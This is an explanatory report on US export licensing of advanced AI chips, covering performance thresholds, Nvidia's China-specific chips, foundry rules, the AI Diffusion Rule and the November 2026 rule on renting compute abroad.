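# Licensing Nvidia AI Chips and Remote Access to AI Data Centres

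## AI chips, rented computing power and export licences

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer in another country. Since October 2022 the United States has used these licences to control who can get the most powerful AI chips, most of which come from the American company Nvidia. Since November 2026 it has also required licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces these rules.

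### What the chips do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other current AI. A neural network stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, the chip multiplies the input by these weights and adds up the products, layer after layer. An accelerator does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The design comes from graphics cards, which need the same parallel arithmetic to draw images. Researchers began training neural networks on graphics cards around 2010 to 2012, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues date the present era of AI from that change in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

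A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, and a single chip is far too slow to train one. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit for comparing other chips, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A single H100 at full speed would need about 3,200 years for a run of that size (10^26 ÷ 10^15 = 10^11 seconds). Twenty thousand H100s would need 58 days at full speed, or nearly five months at 40% of full speed.

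Chips fall short of full speed partly because they wait for data from memory and from one another. The weights of a frontier model do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers spread the model over many chips, which must exchange results throughout the run. Data centres therefore place these chips close together and connect them with very fast links. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon's cloud business would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

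Running a finished model, called inference, takes much less computing power than training it. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, but serving a popular model to the public takes thousands. Inference uses more of the world's AI computing power than training does. Chip controls therefore affect both how large a model a foreign company can train and how widely it can offer its models.

Nvidia dominates the supply of AI chips because it adapted its graphics chips to general calculation early, and because developers have spent years writing code for its software, CUDA. A rival has to match the chip and also persuade customers to move that code. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data centre graphics processors above 90%. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises data from the research group Epoch AI on every kind of AI chip, in which Nvidia has a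 little over 60% of total computing power. Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, account for most of the rest. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 financial year, including $107.6 billion from data centres, so a licensing decision about these chips affects nearly all of its business.

### Renting chips in another country

Many AI developers own few of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one data centre and all of another, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

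Renting computing power works the same way at any scale. A cloud provider buys servers and installs them in its own building or in one where a landlord supplies space, power and cooling. The customer opens an account, then sends its program and data and receives the results over a network. It can do this from another country without ever touching the hardware. The provider can end the arrangement at any time by closing the account or physically disconnecting the servers.

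Chinese companies have used this route on a large scale. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reached about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips. Neither company could have imported the chips freely, but the chips went to Indonesia and Japan, and only data travelled to and from China. US law allowed such rentals when Tan wrote in May 2026. The November 2026 rule has since changed how US law treats large rentals from data centres abroad.

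### Why governments control chips

A government that wants to influence AI could try to control any of its inputs: data, algorithms, skilled people or compute, meaning the amount of computing power available or used. The case for choosing compute is called compute governance. Later writers cite the version by Sastry and colleagues, who credit Tim Hwang with drawing attention to the subject in 2018. Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute.

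AI chips are detectable in large numbers because they use so much power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's stock passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026 and needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Large AI data centres need permits, grid connections and cooling plant, and most of them show up on satellite images. In 2023 the world had perhaps 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts.

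Unlike the talent of a research team, chips can also be counted by inspectors, and they have measurable specifications, such as speed, memory and communication bandwidth, that regulators can write into rules.

The third property is excludability. The holder of a chip can stop others from using it, and while one customer is using it, no one else can. By contrast, once a researcher has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

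A handful of companies control the supply chain for AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. New entrants would need many years and billions of dollars to compete. A government with influence over a few of these companies can therefore affect the supply of nearly every advanced chip in the world.

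Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other inputs, and against the trained model that comes out at the end, as follows.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

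A government that wants to prevent a dangerous model from spreading has a better chance before and during training, when the developer still needs thousands of chips in one place. Once trained, the model is a file that its owner can publish or a thief can steal, and each copy needs only a small number of chips, which can be in places a regulator will struggle to find.

The argument has weak points, several of which its proponents acknowledge. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed limit becomes less effective over time. Some specialised military systems need little compute. Denying chips to a country also gives it a reason to make its own. Satellite images of a data centre do not show what its computers are working on, or for whom. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) finds that existing policies assume, without demonstrating it, that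 technical controls on hardware will work.

An export agency can stop a sale, but once a chip is in a foreign data centre, the operator chooses who can rent it. How much this matters depends on who owns the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. US authorities can deal with these companies directly, but their main leverage over foreign-owned cloud providers is the power to approve or refuse chip purchases.

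### What governments want from the controls

The official reason for the controls is military. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) linked advanced chips to weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, and argued that China wants AI models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The bureau's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. But weapons laboratories and online shops can use the same chips, so an agency that wants to keep them from the laboratories has to decide how much commercial trade to give up.

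Keeping a technological lead is a separate aim, and people who share it disagree about what it requires. According to Tan, supporters of tight controls fear that Chinese developers will use American chips to catch up with American models and then take their customers. Nvidia answers that foreign developers who build on American chips stay dependent on them. In 2023, BIS wrote that it had designed the first controls to avoid undercutting American technology leadership or interfering unduly with trade.

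Governments can also bargain with export controls. In 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted Chinese companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries. China responded with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and weapons, and the two sides then suspended both measures for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the US suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless it was extended. Tan thinks this kind of leverage is waning because the Chinese government has been pushing its technology companies towards domestic chips.

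AI safety researchers add a purpose that US rules seldom state, which is to slow or supervise the development of dangerous AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that states can be confident nobody is secretly building a dangerous system if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are doing something harmless. US policy came closest to this with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide chip licensing that BIS never enforced. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that the rule offered large clusters of chips to buyers who accepted safety and security conditions.

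The aims of preventing military use, bargaining with China and supervising foreign developers conflict. An agency that fears military use should refuse a sale whatever China offers in return, but a negotiator needs to be able to approve one in exchange for concessions. Supervision works best if foreign developers keep using chips and clouds that the supervisor can observe, and a strict ban pushes them towards ones it can't.

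### The parts of a licence system

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the American rules on goods with both civilian and military uses. They cover shipments out of the United States, but BIS can also require a licence for a *reexport*, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, or an *in-country transfer*, which is a change of user or use within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR also apply to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. Without this rule, US law might never apply to a chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia.

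An exporter has to establish four facts about a sale.

- **The item.** BIS gives controlled goods a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090.
- **The destination.** The EAR sort countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, China among them, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. The chip rules name Macau alongside D:5.
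- **The end user.** This is the party that will finally have the item. BIS keeps an Entity List of named foreign parties that need a licence for some or all controlled goods. For advanced chips it also looks at where a company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. A *restricted company* is one for which the answer is Macau or a D:5 country.
- **The end use.** This is what the item will do on arrival. BIS may forbid a use, such as work on a weapon, even where it would allow the same buyer to have the same item for something else.

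If any of these facts triggers a *licence requirement*, the exporter must get a licence from BIS before the sale, unless the sale meets the conditions for an *exception*. The October 2023 rule, for example, created an exception for certain chips if the exporter notifies BIS in advance.

If no exception applies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges the application under a *review policy*. Applicants can expect approval under a presumption of approval unless BIS finds a reason against the sale, while under a presumption of denial they can expect refusal unless they persuade BIS otherwise. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way. Changing the review policy can matter as much as changing the licence requirement. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) left Nvidia's H200 under a licence requirement for China but replaced the presumption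 of denial with case-by-case review.

Suppose a supplier wants to send 1,000 servers with eight B200s each, 8,000 chips in all, to a data centre in Japan. If the buyer is a Japanese company that will use them for its own research, BIS requires no licence. If the buyer is the Japanese subsidiary of a Shanghai company, the supplier needs a licence because of where the parent is headquartered. If a Japanese cloud provider buys the servers to rent them all to the Shanghai company, the sale needed no licence before 19 November 2026, but now needs one if the supplier knows of the plan, because the rental is well above the amount of compute that BIS allows without a licence.

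Holland & Knight (2026) recount that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test from one part of the EAR to another, so when BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule, companies asked whether the test still applied. BIS replied on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement remained in force, wherever in the world the subsidiary operates, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

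### The main rules by date

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long expansion of the controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". Most of the steps were interim final rules, which take effect while BIS is still collecting public comments. Following an executive order on the "Era of Super Intelligence", BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where it used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so an "advanced SI semiconductor" in the newest rule is an advanced AI chip. The new term does not indicate how capable the software is.

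- **October 2022:** BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.
- **October 2023:** BIS revises the chip criteria, covers more countries and adds the headquarters test.
- **January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide chip licensing and a control on the weights of some models.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
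- **January 2026:** BIS moves the H200 and comparable or weaker chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
- **May 2026:** BIS confirms that the headquarters test still applies to subsidiaries abroad.
- **November 2026:** BIS extends licensing to data centres that rent to restricted companies, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

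## Deciding which chips need a licence

An exporter must be able to tell before a sale whether a chip is a controlled AI chip. BIS defines these chips mainly by two numbers, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Anyone can calculate both from a chip's published speed and the size of its silicon.

### Calculating the two numbers

TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do in a second:

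**TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation**

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips do more operations a second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992 either way. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the exporter must use the highest figure.

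BIS writes the formula as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, and each step is one multiplication and one addition. Nvidia counts each step as two operations, so its figures already include the factor of 2.

Many of the speeds Nvidia publishes must be halved to calculate a chip's TPP, because they are speeds "with sparsity", a technique in which the developer sets half of a model's weights to zero and the chip skips them. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity. The H100's data sheet gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity, which is 1,979 trillion without it. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832.

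Performance density relates this power to the size of the chip:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the silicon in square millimetres**

The area includes only silicon with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface like fins. Manufacturers have used them since roughly the 16/14-nanometre generation. Without a density test, a buyer could replace one controlled chip with several small uncontrolled ones. If a designer split the A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density as the A100, and the three together could do much of its work.

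BIS combines the two numbers into two control categories. A chip belongs to a category if it meets either of that category's rows.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips in both categories need licences for China, but exporters of data-centre chips in 3A090.b may be able to use the exception for sales they notify BIS about in advance. Gaming and other chips not designed or marketed for data centres are outside both categories if their TPP is below 4,800. BIS set these thresholds in October 2023, and Morrison Foerster's list of the changes in November 2026 doesn't include any changes to them.

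The next table applies the thresholds to five Nvidia chips, using 8-bit speeds without sparsity.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
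| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | At most 1,716 | At least 21 | 3A090.a |

The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package. The area given for it is an upper limit, because a lithography machine can print a die of at most 858 square millimetres. The exact area does not affect the result, since the B200's TPP is seven and a half times the 4,800 threshold. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, which neither TPP nor performance density measures.

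### The A800, H800 and H20

The first version of the test, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and had an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS chose it because the chips in a training run must keep exchanging results. The A100 met both limits, with a score of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

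Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market. The A800 was an A100 with its interconnect slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was an H100 slowed from 900 to 400. Both kept essentially all of the arithmetic speed that matters for AI, and neither needed a licence.

The slower links turned out to be a modest handicap, because engineers can arrange a training run so that chips exchange less data or exchange it while they calculate. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS later wrote in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it had learned of uncontrolled chips with nearly the same training capability as the controlled ones. In October 2023 it therefore dropped the interconnect limit, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, and added performance density as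 a criterion.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for the new thresholds. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 at which 3A090.b begins for a chip of its density. Nvidia used the H100's full 814-square-millimetre die with much of its arithmetic circuitry switched off. The unused silicon still counts towards the chip's area, which lowers its density. On any die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same TPP would have given a density above 3.2 and put the chip in 3A090.b.

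The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory is faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second against the H100's 3,350. It also keeps the H100's full interconnect speed, which BIS had stopped limiting.

Memory speed, or bandwidth, matters most when a language model is generating text. The model produces one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so when serving a single user it can generate about 57 tokens a second (4,000 ÷ 70), compared with about 48 for an H100.

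The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users. A chip can read the weights once and use them to produce a token for each of several users, so memory traffic stays about the same while the arithmetic grows. Each token in this example takes about 140 billion operations, two for every weight. On these figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. Real systems reach their limits sooner because they must also read a stored record of each conversation.

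The H20 is therefore poorly suited to training a large model from scratch but well suited to running a model that generates long answers. Developers also have models generate huge numbers of trial answers during later stages of training, so training and running a model now overlap. In April 2025, the US government required a licence for the H20 by writing to Nvidia directly, without changing the published thresholds.

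### The January 2026 limits on power and memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first included memory bandwidth in its tests for finished AI chips in January 2026. An application to export a chip to China now gets case-by-case review if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is the chip's working memory, and total DRAM bandwidth is the combined speed of all connections between that memory and the processor, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

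These limits divide the chips that already need a licence into those BIS will consider for China and those it expects to refuse. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800, is about a quarter below each limit. The B200, at 36,000 and 8,000, exceeds both.

BIS's other example of an eligible chip is AMD's MI325X. AMD's figures give it a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so the TPP limit is less than half a per cent above the chip's. BIS seems to have picked two products it was willing to consider and set the limits to fit them.

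Nvidia could fit a B200 under both limits by disabling about 42% of its arithmetic and 19% of its memory bandwidth. BIS ruled this out by accepting only products already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. The applicant must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. A similar condition in 2022 would have excluded the A800 and H800, which did not yet exist.

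Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. If a supplier sends an H200 to China directly from Taiwan, BIS still presumes denial.

### How US law reaches chips made abroad

US control over chips from foreign factories rests on the foreign direct product rule. The version for advanced chips has two main conditions:

- **How the chip was made.** The chip is a direct product of specified American technology or software, or it comes from a factory that is itself such a product. It is enough for a major piece of the factory's equipment to be one.
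- **What the chip is.** It meets the specifications of a controlled category, such as 3A090.

TSMC and Samsung make advanced chips with American design software and machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so these chips meet the condition on manufacturing whatever the designer's nationality. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), US law applies to the chip even though no American company designed, made or bought it.

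The rule has also expanded geographically since 2022, when it covered chips going to China. The October 2023 version added most countries in Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which the United States lists over concerns about national security and missile technology. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made the coverage worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this part when it rescinded most of the rest in November 2026. Under worldwide coverage, the exporter must make the same four checks as for a shipment from the United States, but not every shipment needs a licence.

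BIS can also aim a direct product rule at named companies. In 2023 it listed 13 Chinese entities that develop advanced chips. Foundries then needed a licence to send these entities the chips they had ordered, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In late 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added direct product rules for some chipmaking equipment. It also introduced controls on some high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory beside the processor in most AI chips, when sold on its own.

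In practice, the rule depends on foreign foundries having a reason to comply. TSMC has strong reasons because it needs American machines, spare parts and customers. A Chinese foundry that is already under US restrictions has less reason to comply, even if it uses American machines.

### The presumption that foundries must overcome

A foundry can only follow these rules if it knows what it is making. The customer supplies the design and states the chip's performance, and may lie to get a forbidden chip made. In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat any chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. The A100 has 54 billion transistors.

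By January 2025 BIS had concluded that this was too weak. According to the agency, chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could also order a die just below that number and have another company combine several in one package. The foundry may be barred by contract from analysing the design, and even with the design file an engineer may struggle to work out the chip's performance.

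BIS therefore reversed the burden. It presumes that any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a data-centre chip in 3A090.a. The presumption applies when a foundry, or a company that packages and tests chips for others, wants to export the chip. The exporter must then follow all the rules for 3A090.a unless it can overcome the presumption by one of these routes:

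- **A trusted designer.** BIS has vetted *approved* designers individually, and its first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. *Authorised* designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of the partner countries in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, and have no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. They give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, and the foundry reports it to BIS every quarter.
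- **The foundry's own count.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **An approved packager's count.** One of 24 packaging companies on a BIS list attests to the same limit.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. After 31 December 2026, a designer will count as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed this cut-off from 13 April.

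The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. If the process fits 100 million, the 30 billion limit allows 300 square millimetres of silicon in the whole package. Two 200-square-millimetre dies would each be within the limit, but a package with both would have 40 billion transistors and exceed it, so BIS asks the company that does the packaging for the transistor count.

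A chip can overcome the presumption and still be controlled. Nvidia is an approved designer, but its H100 is in 3A090.a because of its TPP. A low transistor count is even weaker evidence that a chip is not controlled. Simple proportions suggest that a chip below the transistor limit could be in 3A090.a, although BIS considered it very unlikely that such a chip would be an advanced AI chip. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a chip of the same design with 30 billion would have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the 4,800 threshold. A chip a third the size of an A100 would have 18 billion transistors and still be in 3A090.a because of its performance density. A dishonest designer could order either chip, and the foundry could truthfully attest to its transistor count.

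### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the routes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has now withdrawn the transistor-count routes from designers in places that face a licence requirement for AI chips. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, neither the foundry's count nor the packager's can be used any longer if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Only the trusted-designer route remains for these designers.

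The change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia to order AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries, with the transistors split up to stay below the limit.

Suppose a Singaporean company has designed a network chip with 20 billion transistors and wants TSMC to make and package it. Before 19 November 2026, TSMC could count the transistors, attest to the number and ship the chip. Now the presumption stands, and TSMC needs a licence to send the company the chip because Singapore is one of the countries for which BIS has begun to require licences. The company cannot become an authorised designer, since Singapore is in neither A:1 nor A:5. To avoid the licence requirement, it would have to apply for approval, which it could not do if its ultimate parent were in Shanghai.

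Small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor-count routes, according to 이, and the Korean industry fears the loss of their orders. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, Samsung among them. Part of the burden of the change therefore falls on honest small companies and their suppliers, and its size will depend on how quickly BIS processes applications for approval.

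### Fixed or moving thresholds

A fixed threshold lets an exporter do the calculation once and know whether a chip needs a licence, which matters to companies without specialist lawyers. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that smaller companies would either break the rule unknowingly or refuse legitimate sales out of caution. BIS rejected the complaint that only a few experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the chip calculations in 2023.

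The same clarity helps companies design chips just below the threshold, as Nvidia did with the A800, H800 and H20. A company can redesign a product in months, while BIS took a year to replace its first test. An agency can make this harder by limiting several properties at once, because a chip with weak arithmetic, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed is less useful than a chip with only one of those weaknesses. It can also restrict approval to products already on sale, as BIS did in January 2026, or write to a company about a particular chip, as it did with the H20. Letters are quick, but they are less predictable than a fixed threshold, and predictability was a reason for having one.

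As chips improve, a fixed threshold also covers more ordinary products, so BIS spends more of its time on sales that matter less. In 2022 the 4,800 threshold was just below the A100, a two-year-old product, and the H100 exceeded it by a factor of 3.3. The B200 exceeds it by a factor of 7.5. BIS anticipated this problem in the foundry rules, where the transistor limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises on dates announced in advance.

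The threshold could instead move with the market. Suppose BIS controlled every chip with at least a quarter of the TPP of Nvidia's best product. The threshold would have been 3,958 when the H100 was the best and would have risen to 9,000 with the B200, releasing the A100 but not the H100. China would stay a constant proportion behind, and BIS would not have to negotiate a new number each time. But China's chips would still improve every year in absolute terms, which is a problem if the concern is that a certain amount of compute makes a certain weapon possible. Nvidia could also raise the limit on its own exports by launching a faster chip.

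The case for tying the licence threshold to China's best chip is that refusing to sell something Chinese buyers can get at home costs American companies revenue and achieves little. In the 2022 comments, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by the controls. US rules already consider foreign alternatives elsewhere. BIS reviews some applications connected with supercomputers and chipmaking case by case if a foreign product not subject to the licence requirement does the same job.

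It is hard to decide what China's best chip is. Analysts estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 12,500, and has a memory bandwidth of about 3,200 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H20 has a fifth of that TPP but a quarter more bandwidth, so it is far behind the Chinese chip or ahead of it, depending on the work. Specifications also don't measure supply. If Huawei can make only a few 910Cs, importing a million chips of equal quality would greatly increase China's computing power. A threshold tied to Chinese products would also give Chinese companies a reason to announce impressive chips before they could make them in quantity.

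A threshold for a single chip doesn't limit how many chips a buyer can have. About 6.7 H20s match the TPP of one H100, and a buyer with enough money can buy them and the extra electricity and networking they need. BIS partly addressed this in November 2026 by adding up TPP across a whole data centre when it decides whether a rental needs a licence. For individual chips, the most workable course is probably to keep the fixed formulas, add memory bandwidth to them, and review the numbers every year on a known date. Tighter limits should take effect soon after they are decided. BIS refused a six-month delay in 2022 because Chinese buyers would have used it to stockpile.

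## Deciding which buyers and countries need a licence

After choosing which chips to control, BIS has to decide which sales need a licence. US rules can require one because of where the chip is going, where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, or who the buyer is.

### Place, parent company or name

A destination test is the simplest for exporters, who only need to know where the chip will end up. Since 2023 the United States has applied one to 45 countries, according to Hawkins in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*. They include China and most of the Middle East. The buyer's home country makes no difference under this test, so an American company needs a licence to equip its laboratory in Shanghai, while a Shanghai company can have the same chips delivered without a licence to a subsidiary in a country the test doesn't cover.

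A headquarters test covers a Chinese company's subsidiary wherever it is. But the exporter has to find out who owns the buyer, and the chain of holding companies may run through places where ownership is secret. The test also misses a company that has moved its headquarters out of China, and a foreign company that rents its chips to a Chinese one.

BIS can use a list of names to act on evidence about a particular company in any country, but new companies are easy to create. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* describes how listed parties kept setting up new affiliates, which BIS had to add to the Entity List one by one.

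BIS can also use a list to grant permission. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates normally need a licence, but in July 2026 BIS gave the Emirati company G42 licence-free access to advanced American AI technology, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm with History of Tech* (2026).

The table applies each test on its own to five buyers, with China as the only country in the destination test.

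| Buyer | Destination | Headquarters | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai company, at home | Caught | Caught | Only if listed |
| Its subsidiary in Malaysia | Missed | Caught | Only if listed |
| Malaysian front company with a hidden Shanghai parent | Missed | Caught if the seller finds the parent | Only once BIS finds and lists it |
| Malaysian cloud company that rents to the Shanghai company | Missed | Missed | Only if listed |
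| American company's laboratory in Shanghai | Caught | Missed | Only if listed |

### The headquarters rule

The first chip controls, in October 2022, covered shipments to China, so a Chinese company could still have A100s delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS ended this with the headquarters rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023. Since then, exporters have needed a licence to send chips in 3A090.a or 3A090.b, or computers containing them, to a restricted company anywhere in the world.

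The test is based on where a company has its headquarters, not where it is registered. Many Chinese internet companies register offshore. Alibaba's parent, for example, is a Cayman Islands company with its headquarters in Hangzhou, so a test based on registration would have missed it.

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to a group headquartered in Shenzhen. The Malaysian company is a restricted company because of its Shenzhen parent, and a seller who checked only as far as the Singaporean owner would miss this. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) advises both exporters and resellers to investigate the corporate structure of the customer and the end user.

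### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS instead required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, then set out who was exempt. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* describes three tiers of countries.

- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there were exempt from licensing.
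- **Tier 2** was most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore. Applications had a presumption of approval, up to a cap for each country.
- **Tier 3** was Macau and the D:5 countries, with a presumption of denial.

The cap for a Tier 2 country was a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,832) or 22,000 B200s. Small orders did not count towards the cap. Under an exception, each buyer could import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

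Companies with bigger plans could apply for trusted data-centre status, which the EAR call *validated end user* status. BIS would examine the company and the security of its data centres in advance, and the company could then import chips without a licence for each shipment. There were two versions:

- **Universal status** was for companies from Tier 1. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud provider with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia.
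- **National status** was for companies from Tier 2. Each could have imported the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s into a country by the end of 2027, more than six times the ordinary cap for the whole country.

The argument for the rule was that if only some countries need licences, a smuggler can set up a buyer in a country that doesn't need one. Under worldwide licensing, every large order from outside the closest allies would have come from a company that BIS had examined or that had applied for a licence. The caps would have kept most of the largest clusters in the United States and partner countries. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS also meant to limit China's access to computing power in offshore data centres, which the headquarters rule did not cover.

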